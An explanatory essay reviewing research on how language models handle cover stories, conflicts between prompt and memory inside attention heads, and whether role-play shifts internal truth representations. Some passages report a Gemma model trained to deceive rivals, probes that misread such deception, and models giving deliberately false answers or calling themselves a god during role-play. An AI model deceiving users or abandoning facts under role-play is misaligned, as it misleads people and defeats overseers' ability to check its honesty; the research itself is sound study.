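Suppose a Minesweeper player faces three hidden cells in a row, A, B and C. A clue of "1" touches A and B, so exactly one of those two holds a mine. Another "1" touches B and C. Together, the clues allow either a single mine at B or mines at both A and C. If the player also knows that the row contains exactly one mine, it has to be at B.

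The same puzzle can be told as a story in which the cells are parcels in a post room and the mines are bombs. The clues and the count stay the same, so the bomb still has to be in parcel B. Only the *cover story*, meaning the setting of the problem, has changed. If a model answers "B" for the original puzzle and "A and C" for the bombs, the story has overridden a rule of inference that still applies.

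The case is less simple without the count. If each cell independently holds a mine with probability p, the odds of the first layout against the second are

p(1 − p)² : p²(1 − p) = (1 − p) : p

With p = 0.2, the mine is at B 80% of the time. A story can legitimately change this probability by adding information. For example, if the bomber in the post room always plants bombs in pairs, the answer is A and C. So a fair test needs a story that adds no such information.

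The website Rosencrantz describes a test of this sort on language models. It is a personal project, apparently written by AI personas, so it is weak evidence at best.

### Colouring graphs and avoiding exes

Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025), in *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, ran a much larger test called EHOP. It uses three problems that are *NP-hard*, which means that a fast general method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Each problem comes in its textbook wording and in three cover stories:

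- *Graph colouring*: colour the nodes of a network so that no two connected nodes match, using as few colours as possible. In one story, the nodes are friends, the connections are past romances and the colours are birthday parties, and the host wants to keep exes apart.
- *Knapsack*: choose the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. In one story, the items are sights in Paris, each with a score and a visiting time.
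- *Travelling salesman*: find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In one story, the cities are United Nations representatives, and the aim is to seat them around a table with as little tension as possible between neighbours.

The researchers also inverted the rules. In inverted graph colouring, no two *unconnected* nodes may share a colour. In inverted knapsack, the goal is to find the least valuable set of items that reaches a minimum weight, and in the inverted travelling salesman problem, it is to find the longest trip.

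An inverted problem could easily be harder than the original, so the researchers changed the data to compensate. For graph colouring, they connected every unconnected pair of nodes and disconnected the rest, which leaves the best colouring the same. For knapsack, they set the minimum weight to the total weight minus the old limit, so the best choice is the set of items the original solution left out. For the travelling salesman problem, they replaced each distance d with m − d + s, where m is the largest distance and s is a small random number. A trip through n cities has n legs, so its new length is n(m + s) minus its old length, and the longest trip under the new distances is the shortest under the old ones.

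Matching the two versions rules out some uninteresting explanations for a difference between them. For instance, a limit on how much a model can compute per token should hurt performance on both versions about equally.

The table gives the percentage of 150 random cases that each model solved optimally. The cover-story column averages the results for the three stories. GPT-4o received one worked example and wrote out a chain of thought. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, received no example.

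| Model | Problem | Textbook | Cover stories | Inverted textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Graph colouring | 60.0 | 55.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | Knapsack | 50.0 | 47.8 | 45.3 |
| GPT-4o | Travelling salesman | 37.3 | 28.2 | 28.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Graph colouring | 100.0 | 97.1 | 38.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Knapsack | 62.7 | 62.4 | 67.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Travelling salesman | 34.7 | 22.7 | 28.0 |

On graph colouring, the cover stories lowered GPT-4o's score by only 4.7 percentage points, while inversion lowered it by 59.3. DeepSeek-R1's score fell by 2.9 and 62.0 points, respectively. Duchnowski and colleagues treat both kinds of change as evidence that models rely heavily on what they saw in training. But only the cover stories keep the problem the same. Inversion replaces a rule, as base 9 does in arithmetic, so a model can do badly on inverted problems without being swayed by stories.

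To test whether the models had simply missed the word "unconnected" and followed the ordinary rule, the researchers counted how many of GPT-4o's wrong answers to inverted problems would have been optimal under the ordinary rules. The average over the three problems was 10%, and they conclude that the trouble goes deeper than misreading a word. But the figure was 28.6% for graph colouring and under 1% for the other two. GPT-4o finds the best colouring only 60% of the time when the ordinary rule applies, so even if it had always followed that rule, only about 60% of its answers would have matched. By this rough estimate, following the ordinary rule could account for nearly half of the graph-colouring failures.

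### Wrong answers and missing ones

DeepSeek-R1's scores are harder to interpret because the researchers capped its output at about 10,000 tokens, and it tended to check each step repeatedly. They read 100 of the failed attempts it made without a solver and found that 93 had hit the cap before reaching an answer. A lower score may therefore mean that the model ran out of tokens, not that it misunderstood the problem.

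The detailed results help to separate the two. With the graph-colouring cover stories, 2.7 of the 2.9 points that R1 lost were responses with no usable answer. On the travelling salesman, all of its failures in the table were of this kind, so the drop of 12 points under cover stories probably means that the stories led to longer reasoning. (Knapsack may hide the same thing. In the textbook version, every failure counted as a legal but poor packing, and in the inverted version every failure counted as an illegal one. A blank answer scored as an empty bag would produce exactly this pattern.)

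On inverted graph colouring, by contrast, R1 gave a wrong colouring in 49.3% of cases and no usable answer in only 12.7%, so most of its 62-point loss is real. Qwen3-32B's drop in reasoning mode, from 77.3% to 34.7%, does not confirm this result, because every failure on the inverted version was a missing answer and its cap was even tighter than R1's.

The cover stories had their largest effects with a method that should have been less sensitive to them. The researchers asked GPT-4o to translate each problem into a program, and an exact solver then did all the searching. On graph colouring, the score fell from 56.0% with the textbook wording to 12.2% with the cover stories. On the travelling salesman, it fell from 86.0% to 48.9%. Part of the graph-colouring drop occurred because 98.7% of the programs for one of the three stories didn't run. But the other two stories still averaged only 18%,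 mostly because the programs found legal groupings with more groups than necessary, so the stories did interfere with GPT-4o's translation. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better on graph colouring with the stories than without them.

These models are now well behind the best ones, which would presumably colour nine nodes without trouble.

### When a story helps

Duchnowski and colleagues also combined the two changes, telling the inverted problems as stories. The stories helped a great deal on graph colouring. DeepSeek-R1 solved 38.0% of the inverted cases in the textbook wording and between 77.3% and 86.7% in the three stories. Its wrong answers almost disappeared, and nearly all the remaining failures were missing answers. GPT-4o improved from 0.7% to between 14.0% and 47.3%.

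A likely reason is that the textbook wording leads the model to apply the textbook rule. Almost everything written about colouring a network says that connected nodes must have different colours. In one of the inverted stories, a teacher wants the groups to have fun, so only students who are friends can share a group, and nothing about that setting suggests the opposite rule. But the stories also state the rule more fully, and this one states it twice, so some of the gain may come from clearer instructions.

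*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* supports the first explanation. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) removed the difficulty from famous puzzles with small edits. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour. That would require two colours to reach zero together, but each meeting changes the difference between any two colours by 0 or 3, and the starting differences of 2, 2 and 4 are not divisible by three. Changing the 13 to 15 makes the puzzle trivial, because the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off and all turn maroon.

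Malek and colleagues compared nine models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Eight did worse on easy versions of famous puzzles than on the originals, often because they reused steps from the famous solution. The researchers then moved 64 of the easy puzzles to new settings. For example, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams when they meet. All nine models improved, by 5 to 19 percentage points. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, and o3 from 75% to 80%.

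o3 answered about three more of the 64 puzzles correctly, and the rewriting could have made some puzzles clearer. Still, it would be odd for all nine models to gain by chance. A new cover story seems to help when the familiar wording would have misled the model, and it should hurt when that wording would have led to the right solution.

### Squirrels, knapsacks and queens

That prediction holds fairly well in *constraint modelling*, which means turning a problem described in words into variables and rules that a solver can use. Pellegrino and Mauro (2025), in *When Words Change the Model*, gave GPT-4, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 ten problems from a standard online library, plus Sudoku. Claude correctly identified all 11 in their original wording. When the setting changed, Claude and DeepSeek-R1 tied for the best score, with 8 out of 11.

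One of the problems asks for a production schedule for cars with different optional features. Pellegrino and Mauro changed the cars to knapsacks with accessories, and all three models failed because they treated the number of knapsacks to make as a single total, when the problem sets a separate number for each type. None of them had made this mistake with the cars. The phrase "a certain number of different knapsacks" in the new description is vague, but the original sentence about cars is about as vague. The models had probably seen the car problem in training and used it to fill in the missing detail.

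All three models handled a version of Sudoku that asked for queens in different outfits on a nine-by-nine chessboard, where queens attack only those in the same outfit. GPT-4 also identified it as a form of Sudoku. When Pellegrino and Mauro added a misleading goal, to "maximise" the number of outfits on the board, the models wrongly formulated an optimisation problem, although the original puzzle only requires a valid arrangement. Across the 11 problems, the best score with both changes was 5.

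Some of this may be due to the models following the request as written, since a user who asks for a maximum usually wants one. The drop from 11 to 8 is better evidence than the drop to 5, but neither is strong, because each model had only one attempt per problem and Pellegrino and Mauro judged the results by hand.

In a study of planning, changing the setting did not lower average performance. Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, asked GPT-4o to write programs meant to solve every task of a given type, such as moving cars between places by ferry. They borrowed the idea of cover stories from EHOP and replaced the ferry with a squirrel that carries nuts between trees. Across seven types of task, the programs solved an average of 76% of tasks with the original names and 76% with the new ones. With meaningless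 names such as "action_1", the average fell to 35%.

The averages are identical partly by luck. Hiking tasks went from 33% to 100% with the new names, while two other types fell by 33 points each. Each type had only three runs, so one good or bad program can move a score by 33 points. The method also tests each program on sample tasks and lets the model fix its mistakes, which may correct errors caused by the story before scoring.

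The drop with meaningless names is large enough to take seriously. Meaningful names are useful here, although in syllogisms replacing words with letters can help because the meanings are a distraction. Someone who has never seen the squirrel problem still knows that you have to pick up a nut before you can carry it, and GPT-4o apparently benefits from such knowledge in any setting that makes sense.

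### Linda the bank teller

The cover stories so far are mostly neutral about the answer. Psychologists have also written stories that pull the reader toward the wrong one. In the best-known example, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983, Linda is a bright, outspoken woman who studied philosophy and cares deeply about social justice. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? Most people choose the second. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If A stands for "bank teller" and B for "feminist", then

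P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B)

The last term cannot be negative, so P(A and B) ≤ P(A), however well the description fits a feminist. Choosing the combination is the *conjunction fallacy*. The reasoner relies on plausibility instead of a formal rule, as in belief bias with syllogisms.

Two recent studies seem to disagree about how often language models commit the conjunction fallacy. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, July 2026) reported low rates for five models. In English, Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 never rated a combination as more likely than one of its parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%. The study also tested three of the models in nine other languages, where the highest rate was 15%, for Haiku in Chinese. The test has only ten sets of questions, and the rates come in steps of five points, so Mistral's 10% may be two mistakes.

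In October, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues tested Jev, a model that picks from fixed options and returns probabilities without generating text (*Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, 2026). Jev chose correctly in all 500 trials of the original problem but wrongly in all 500 trials of an edited version, where its confidence averaged about 95%.

Their paper doesn't print the wording of either version, so we can't tell exactly what they edited. It says only that both versions ask whether a person is more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. The edit could have changed the person's name, the job, the description or several of these at once, and each would suggest a different explanation. If a new name alone reversed the answer, that would be strong evidence that Jev had memorised the Linda problem. A new description might simply have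 made the activist group more tempting.

The 1,000 trials also repeat only two prompts, each with the options in both orders, so they show that Jev's answers are stable but provide little evidence about other problems. Imperatrice and colleagues therefore wrote 30 more scenarios, which varied in subject, wording, grammar, language and how plausible the added detail was. Jev was wrong in 53.96% of the trials of these new scenarios. It was always wrong in nine scenarios and always right in eleven, and in two others it went from always wrong to always right when the options changed places. The failure therefore isn't limited to one edit, but its cause is hard to identify because so many things varied at once.

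The form of the question may explain much of the gap between the two studies. Jev had to compare the two options directly, while Cho and Koshiyama asked for each probability in a separate message, as a number from 0 to 100. A reader who sees "bank teller" next to "bank teller and feminist" may take the first to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist, and on that reading the second can be more likely. This reading is less likely when the questions are separate. The models also differ, since Jev's makers built it for quick judgements and the other five are general-purpose.

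But asking separately doesn't make models coherent in general. Cho and Koshiyama also asked 16 models for the probability that something would succeed and, in a separate message, the probability that it would not. The two should add up to 100%, but GPT-5.4's totals averaged 110% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's about 92%, and no model's average was within four points of 100%. When the scenario stated the probability outright, the models repeated it and the errors disappeared.

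A single extra sentence of story, such as one about whether a startup's founder has experience, also had a large effect. The gap between an encouraging sentence and a discouraging one was 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet. Such a shift can be reasonable, since experience is a good reason to expect success, just as a bomber's habits are a good reason to suspect parcels A and C. In Linda's case, it would be a mistake only if the story led the model to rate her being a feminist bank teller as more probable than her being a bank teller. A better version of the Jev experiment would change one detail of the description at a time and word the first option as "a bank teller, whether or not she is a feminist".

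## What happens inside the network when context and memory disagree?

GPT-2 can complete "iPhone was developed by" with "Apple". If the prompt starts with "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google", it usually outputs "Google" instead. The scores of both answers rise as the text passes through the network, and the model outputs the answer with the higher final score. Researchers can often reverse the result by changing one or two attention heads, but the same head may favour the prompt's answer in one case and the remembered answer in another.

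### How the scores add up

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, write a layer's update to the vector at each position as

xˡ = xˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

Here xˡ is the vector after layer l, aˡ is what the attention heads add, and mˡ is what the feed-forward layer adds. After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token. Since the vector is a sum, each token's score is also a sum (apart from a rescaling step), with a contribution from every head and every feed-forward layer. Multiplying one component's output by the same matrix gives a rough idea of which tokens' scores it raises or lowers. This technique, the *logit lens*, is least reliable in early layers.

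In GPT-2, the remembered, true answer first gains strength at the subject, "iPhone". When the subject appears in the second sentence, the first feed-forward layer raised that answer's score from 0.90 to 1.93, averaged over many such prompts. The false answer is strongest in the early layers at the word "Google". But the model makes its prediction at the last word, "by", so later attention heads have to bring the information there. At that position the two scores stay close until about the fifth layer. The false answer's score then becomes higher, and it ended up higher in 96% of 10,000 prompts.

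The attention heads carry both the remembered answer and the false one to the end of the text. In GPT-2, they contributed more than the feed-forward layers to the gap between the two answers' scores.

An invented example shows how much one head can matter. Suppose only two answers are possible, and the final scores are 12 for the remembered answer and 10 for the one in the text. The softmax gives the text's answer a probability of

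e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + e¹²) = 1 / (1 + e²) ≈ 0.12

Now suppose another head copies the answer from the text and adds 3 to its score. It leads by 13 to 12, and its probability becomes

e¹³ / (e¹³ + e¹²) = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73

Only the difference between the scores matters, so a head that subtracted 3 from the remembered answer's score would have the same effect. This means we can't tell from the output alone whether the network promoted one answer or suppressed the other. The effect of adding 3 also depends on the starting gap. If the remembered answer had led by 10, the text's answer would have ended up with a probability of about 0.1%.

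### Changing a few heads

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) told models that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital. Among the 384 heads of Pythia-1.4b, they found one that strongly favoured the memorised city. They multiplied its value vectors by −0.7, which reversed and shrank the head's contribution. Across 62,992 prompts about capitals, the model then answered with the city in the text 86.2% of the time, up from 26%, and with the memorised city 4% of the time, down from 43%. The frequency of the country's name in the training data also no longer affected the answers.

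Pushing the model toward its memory was harder. Strengthening the same head raised remembered answers only from 43% to 50%. The intervention also failed on a broader set of facts, where the model gave fewer answers from either memory or context and more that matched neither. The head promotes geographical words, so it seems to deal with places rather than memory in general.

Ortu and colleagues had more success in that direction. In GPT-2, two heads supplied about 70% of the total push against the false answer. Both attended mainly to the false answer, "Google", and lowered its score rather than raising that of "Apple". More attention to a false word can therefore make a model less likely to repeat it. When the researchers took these two heads and multiplied the attention from the last word to "Google" by five, the true answer won 50% of the time, up from 4%. The same change to three heads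 in Pythia-6.9B raised the true answer's rate from 30% to 50%.

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) divided the influential attention heads into *memory heads* and *context heads*, then removed one group or the other. They report that removing context heads increased the use of memory by 44.0%, and removing memory heads increased the use of context by 38.5%.

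Similar methods work when the conflict comes from a picture. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed models absurd scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun, with the text "The wolf is howling at the". LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave "moon" a probability of 78% from the text alone. Adding the picture lowered that to 17% and brought "sun" to 26%. Attention mostly pushed the model towards the answer that matched the picture, while feed-forward layers often pushed it towards the common-sense answer. Adjusting 20 attention heads that promoted the picture's answer and 20 that promoted the common-sense answer could raise the share of common-sense answers from 27% to 74% or lower it to 16%. Changing 100 random heads had little effect.

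### Suppressing falsehoods or suppressing copies?

The two GPT-2 heads apparently lower the score of "Google" because it has already appeared in the text, whether or not the claim is true. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by putting the truth in the prompt: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple." If the heads suppressed only false claims, strengthening them should not reduce accuracy here. But GPT-2's rate of correct answers fell below 90% when the researchers multiplied the heads' attention by five, and below 70% when they multiplied it by ten. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at the higher setting, usually because it said "the" or "also" instead.

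Copying may also explain much of the original success. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contains the right answer, as "Apple A5" does when the question is who developed it. With the attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others. Once the heads had suppressed "Google", the model could often get the right answer by copying "Apple" from the subject. In Pythia, the rate of true answers on prompts without this hint still rose, from about 30% to 40%, so memory contributed something there.

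The heads' roles also depend on the topic and the model. One Pythia-6.9B head promoted the answer in the text when that answer was a location, but the remembered answer when it was a language. Its average effect across all topics was almost zero, so a search for influential heads could easily miss it. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main results in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B but found heads much less specialised in the newer Llama 3.1 8B.

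### One head, opposite effects

An attention head's effect can reverse from one prompt to another, even when the topic and model stay the same. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, compared prompts containing one false sentence about a capital with prompts containing a coherent paragraph of evidence for the false answer. They switched off heads in Gemma-2b one at a time. The table shows how much this changed the probability of the false answer for the four heads whose removal raised that probability most in the one-sentence prompts.

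| Head removed | One false sentence | Paragraph of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Removing either of the last two heads strengthened the false answer when the prompt had one sentence and weakened it when the prompt had a paragraph. This is the role-switching that Fouilhé and colleagues mention, though replacing a sentence with a persuasive paragraph is more than a slight change to the prompt.

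Li and colleagues explain the reversal with a simplified two-layer transformer in which a single head does both jobs. It can attend to the answer in the text, with a score of C₁, or to the subject of the question, with a score of C₂. It then writes out the copied answer with strength C₃ or the remembered fact with strength C₄. The remembered fact wins if

exp(C₁) · C₃ < exp(C₂) · C₄

The exponentials come from the softmax, which turns attention scores into weights. If C₃ and C₄ are equal, the answer depends only on which position gets more attention. "Memory head" and "context head" are misleading names for such a component because its effect depends on the rest of the prompt. The paper also proves, for a simplified case, that ordinary training can produce such a head.

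Combining interventions that work separately is risky. On the paragraph prompts, Gemma-2b gave the remembered answer, which was the target, a probability of 0.03. Removing the best attention head raised this to 0.12 and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing ten raised it to only 0.14, probably because switching off an early head changes what later heads receive.

Li and colleagues got around this by running the model twice. They chose about five heads with consistent effects across different kinds of prompt, recorded their outputs in the first run, and added scaled copies in the second. On average across six kinds of fact, Gemma-2b's rate of true answers on paragraph prompts rose from 0.2% to 73.4%. Telling the model to rely on its memory raised the rate to only 10.5%, and Jin and colleagues' method raised it to 42.4%. A persuasive paragraph can evidently keep the model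 from giving an answer it remembers while leaving that answer recoverable.

### Context can weaken recall

In the invented example, the remembered answer kept its score of 12 whatever the text contained. But context can also reduce the remembered answer's score by interfering with recall. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) found this in models that accept both text and images. The prompts made a false claim in words, for instance that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, and then asked about the tower, either by name or with a picture. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B gave the remembered answer 2% of the time for named buildings and 83% of the time for pictured ones, the largest gap in the study. The gap varied a lot between models and questions, and was small in Gemma-3-27B.

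To find the cause, the researchers intervened on Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Ministral-3-8B:

1. They disabled five feed-forward layers at a time at the positions of the name or picture. This weakened the remembered answer considerably for pictures but much less for names.
2. They stopped those positions from attending to the false claim. For names, the remembered answer became much more likely.
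3. They blocked the attention again, but restored the feed-forward outputs from the normal run. For names, most of the increase disappeared.

The third step is the most informative because it shows that attention to the false claim made the feed-forward layers contribute less to the remembered answer. If the claim had only added to its own answer's score, restoring the feed-forward outputs should have made little difference.

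With pictures, the second and third steps had little effect. Paraselli and colleagues suggest that the network needs more layers to identify a pictured building, so the claim can't affect recall in time. To test this, they took the picture's vectors from later layers and inserted them at the first layer. The rate of remembered answers then fell close to the rate for names. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably close the gap between pictures and names.

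This kind of suppression can happen without a dedicated mechanism. A vector for the Eiffel Tower that already contains information about Tokyo when it reaches the feed-forward layers may trigger less recall of France. If this lowered the remembered answer's score from 12 to 9 in the invented example, the probability of the text's answer would rise to 73%, even though its score stayed the same.

### Where the network settles the conflict

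A prompt can also contradict itself. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, gave models several examples of a hidden rule, such as addition, and made one example follow a different rule, such as multiplication. Without the examples, the models do no better than chance, so they can't answer from memory. One bad example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. When the bad example turned Qwen3-4B's right answers on the arithmetic task into wrong ones, 81% of those wrong answers followed the bad example's rule.

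Probes could detect both rules in the early and middle layers, but the model's prediction formed only in the late ones. Jiao and colleagues identified early heads that were especially sensitive to the bad example and late heads that supported the right rule less when the bad example was present. Removing five to ten heads of one kind improved accuracy by up to 11% in relative terms in Llama-3.2-3B, but by less than 2% in Qwen3-4B. Removing random heads reduced accuracy.

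When the prompt and memory conflict, the network can select which source to use before it retrieves the answer. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B to follow an instruction either to ignore a passage or to answer only from it. They then gave the model one instruction but replaced its attention outputs in layers 12 to 16 with those recorded under the other. This was enough to switch the answer, even though the passage's answer became likely only after layer 24.

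The researchers next looked for a single direction that represents the choice. Writing h for the vector after layer 16 and u for a direction of length one, they replaced h with

h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu

This replaces the component of h along u with a fixed amount, c. Setting c to 6 should make the model use the passage, and setting it to −6 should make it use memory. The researchers deleted the written instruction and counted a success only when the model gave the right answer at both settings. The trained model succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 95% when it had written instructions and no steering. The same direction worked 73% of the time in the standard chat version of Llama, which had no training on this task. Similar directions worked in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

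A shared direction is compatible with heads whose roles vary, since many later heads can respond to the same vector. The direction concerns whether to use context or memory, unlike the validity direction found with syllogisms or a direction for whether a statement is true. Minder and colleagues found it by contrasting explicit instructions about which source to use. They showed that moving a model along the direction changes its answer, but this doesn't establish that the direction normally determines which source the model uses without such instructions.

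### From one sentence to a story

All these interventions used open models with at most about 12 billion parameters, and none used fiction. Most of the prompts contained one false sentence with a word that the model could repeat. Stories often don't provide such a word. "In love" hadn't appeared earlier in the peanut story, and "carrots" hadn't appeared earlier in the one about cats. In such cases, feed-forward recall probably helps produce the answer that fits the story, so context and memory no longer conflict.

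Minder and colleagues found some evidence that this difference matters. In arithmetic problems, their models followed a passage better when it gave the final result, such as (5 + 1)/2 = 7, than when it changed only a step, such as 5 + 1 = 8.

Stories also rarely repeat a premise in the exact words of a later question. Campregher and colleagues changed the form of the first sentence to "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google." With no intervention, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 22% of prompts, up from 4%. Most other combinations of wording made less difference, and when both sentences had the same unusual form, GPT-2 almost never gave the true answer. A close match between the sentences seems to encourage copying, so the heads that dominate these experiments may matter less in a story.

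The same researchers also replaced "Redefine" with other openings, including "Pretend the following is true", which was their closest test of make-believe. The important GPT-2 heads still favoured the same answers, though the strength of this effect varied somewhat. But GPT-2 was not trained to follow instructions, so it may have processed "Pretend" and "Redefine" in much the same way, and a modern chatbot might respond quite differently.

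Li and colleagues' paragraphs are closer to a story in length and coherence than one-sentence prompts are, although they argue for false claims about the real world. Switching to these paragraphs was enough to reverse the effects of two influential heads, so a head identified with one-sentence prompts could easily have a different effect in a story.

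## Does a model come to represent a story's claims as true?

When a model writes that cats eat only plants, its internal activity may still represent the claim as false, or it may start to represent it as true. The evidence so far suggests that openly fictional stories change this representation very little. A conversation in which the model itself speaks as a character can reverse it, though mostly for the topic under discussion, and the reversal looks more like role-playing than a change of belief.

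Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

### A direction for factual answers

The researchers wrote yes/no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and made "yes" the right answer to half of them. They gave the model each question twice, once with "Yes" filled in as the answer and once with "No", and recorded the internal vector at the answer word. This shows how the model represents both answers, including the one it would never give.

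They then fitted a logistic regression to tell the factual answers from the false ones. It gives answer a to question q the score

φ(q, a) = w · h(q, a) + b

where h is the recorded vector and b is a constant. The list of weights w is the factuality direction. To summarise a set of questions, they computed a *margin*:

margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here aᵢ⁺ is the factual answer to question i and aᵢ⁻ is the false one. If "No" scores 3 on the question about sound and "Yes" scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3 instead. A negative margin means that false answers score higher in total than factual ones along the direction, though a few large reversals could produce this. A conversation that lowers every score by the same amount leaves the margin unchanged.

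### Opposite day

The first version of the direction was fitted to questions with no conversation before them, and it worked well on new questions of the same kind. The researchers then added a short exchange in which the user declares an opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model agrees and gets two easy questions wrong on purpose. When this exchange came first, the margin on new science questions reversed sign and became negative, and Gemma's own accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. A direction fitted to ethical questions also reversed. Both reversals occurred in Qwen3 14B too, with more noise.

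In ordinary conversation, the factual answer is also the answer the model should give, so a direction fitted to ordinary examples might track either factual truth or what the model should say. It would therefore be rash to conclude that a brief game had convinced Gemma that sound travels through space.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how badly this ambiguity can mislead. In a simple game, a model has to tell a secret bit (0 or 1) to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only to those trials could be measuring either one. With rivals, they are always opposites. Jayabahu measured probes by *AUROC*, the chance that a probe scores a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is perfectly backwards. In a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to deceive rivals, the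 ally-only probe scored 0.006 on rival trials. That looks as if the model had lost or hidden the truth. But a probe fitted to both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. (The prompt states the bit, so the second probe may only be reading a copy of it.)

Lampinen and colleagues used the same remedy. They added opposite-day versions of the general questions and refitted their direction, so that the factual answer was no longer always the expected one. Their main results use this more robust direction.

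### Chakras, consciousness and life inside the sun

The researchers next tried two longer conversations. One, from Shanahan and Singler's *Existential conversations with large language models* (2024), is about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, a role-play written by a language model, the chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Gemma had produced neither conversation, but the researchers replayed each script as though Gemma had said the chatbot's lines, and asked questions at different points.

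The table gives the percentage of questions that Gemma answered correctly. These are its answers, not the scores along the direction.

| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
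| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

A model that had merely become confused about chakras would still get about half the questions right, so 0% means that the role-play consistently reversed its answers. The factuality direction showed the same pattern. The margin for general facts stayed roughly where it was, while the margin for the topic of each conversation became negative. (The researchers chose a layer partly because the direction still worked there for general facts, but the pattern was similar across the later layers.)

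The chakras result is easier to interpret than the one on consciousness. In the consciousness case, the "factual" answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) is the standard denial, and philosophers might reasonably object to treating it as settled.

Fiction had much less effect. In two further tests, the user asks for a science-fiction story and the model supplies one. The margin hardly changed after a story about a civilisation inside the sun. It changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model with the tested model's name, but still far less than in the conversations. So a story could make "in love" the most likely description of a peanut without making the network represent peanuts as capable of love, although this experiment didn't test the peanut story.

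The contrast is based on only two stories and two conversations, which differ in more than their framing. After a story, the user's next question is clearly outside the fiction, whereas nothing in the chakras role-play signals that the role has ended. A fairer comparison would put the same claims into a story and a conversation of the same length, then end both in the same way.

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter one changed little. The smallest model may have changed little because it processed the conversation poorly, so this result doesn't show that it is more resistant to fiction. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports a similar case, in which one model's answers looked stable when users doubted established science, but its activations did not clearly represent that doubt.

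### A role or a change of belief?

Lampinen and colleagues favour the view that the network represents claims from the standpoint of whatever role the model is playing, in which case the representations should change back when the role ends. The alternative is that the conversation changes something more like a belief, which should persist after the role ends.

The best evidence for the role interpretation comes from a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. The margin swung back and forth as the tested model took one side and then the other. All the earlier arguments were still in the context, so a belief formed by weighing them should not have reversed with each change of speaker. The model might instead just follow whichever claim came last. Inserting an unrelated exchange before the questions would help to separate these two explanations.

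The researchers also added an ending to the chakras conversation, in which the user reveals that the model was being evaluated and asks it to review its answers, and the model criticises them. This moved the margin a long way back towards the facts, but not above zero. Either the role partly persisted, or one exchange was not enough to outweigh the rest of the conversation. The margin for general facts unexpectedly shrank, though Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.

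Another argument for the role interpretation is weaker than it looks. The researchers held a live conversation with Gemma about consciousness, repeating the original user's messages as closely as they could, and found much the same reversal as in the replayed script. They think this fits role-play because the effect doesn't depend on the model producing the conversation itself. But a network's activations depend only on the text it is given. If Gemma had written a conversation and the researchers had replayed it word for word, the activations would have been identical. The comparison therefore shows only that the reversal can occur with lines Gemma wouldn't have chosen. A persuasive argument could also have that effect, regardless of who wrote it.

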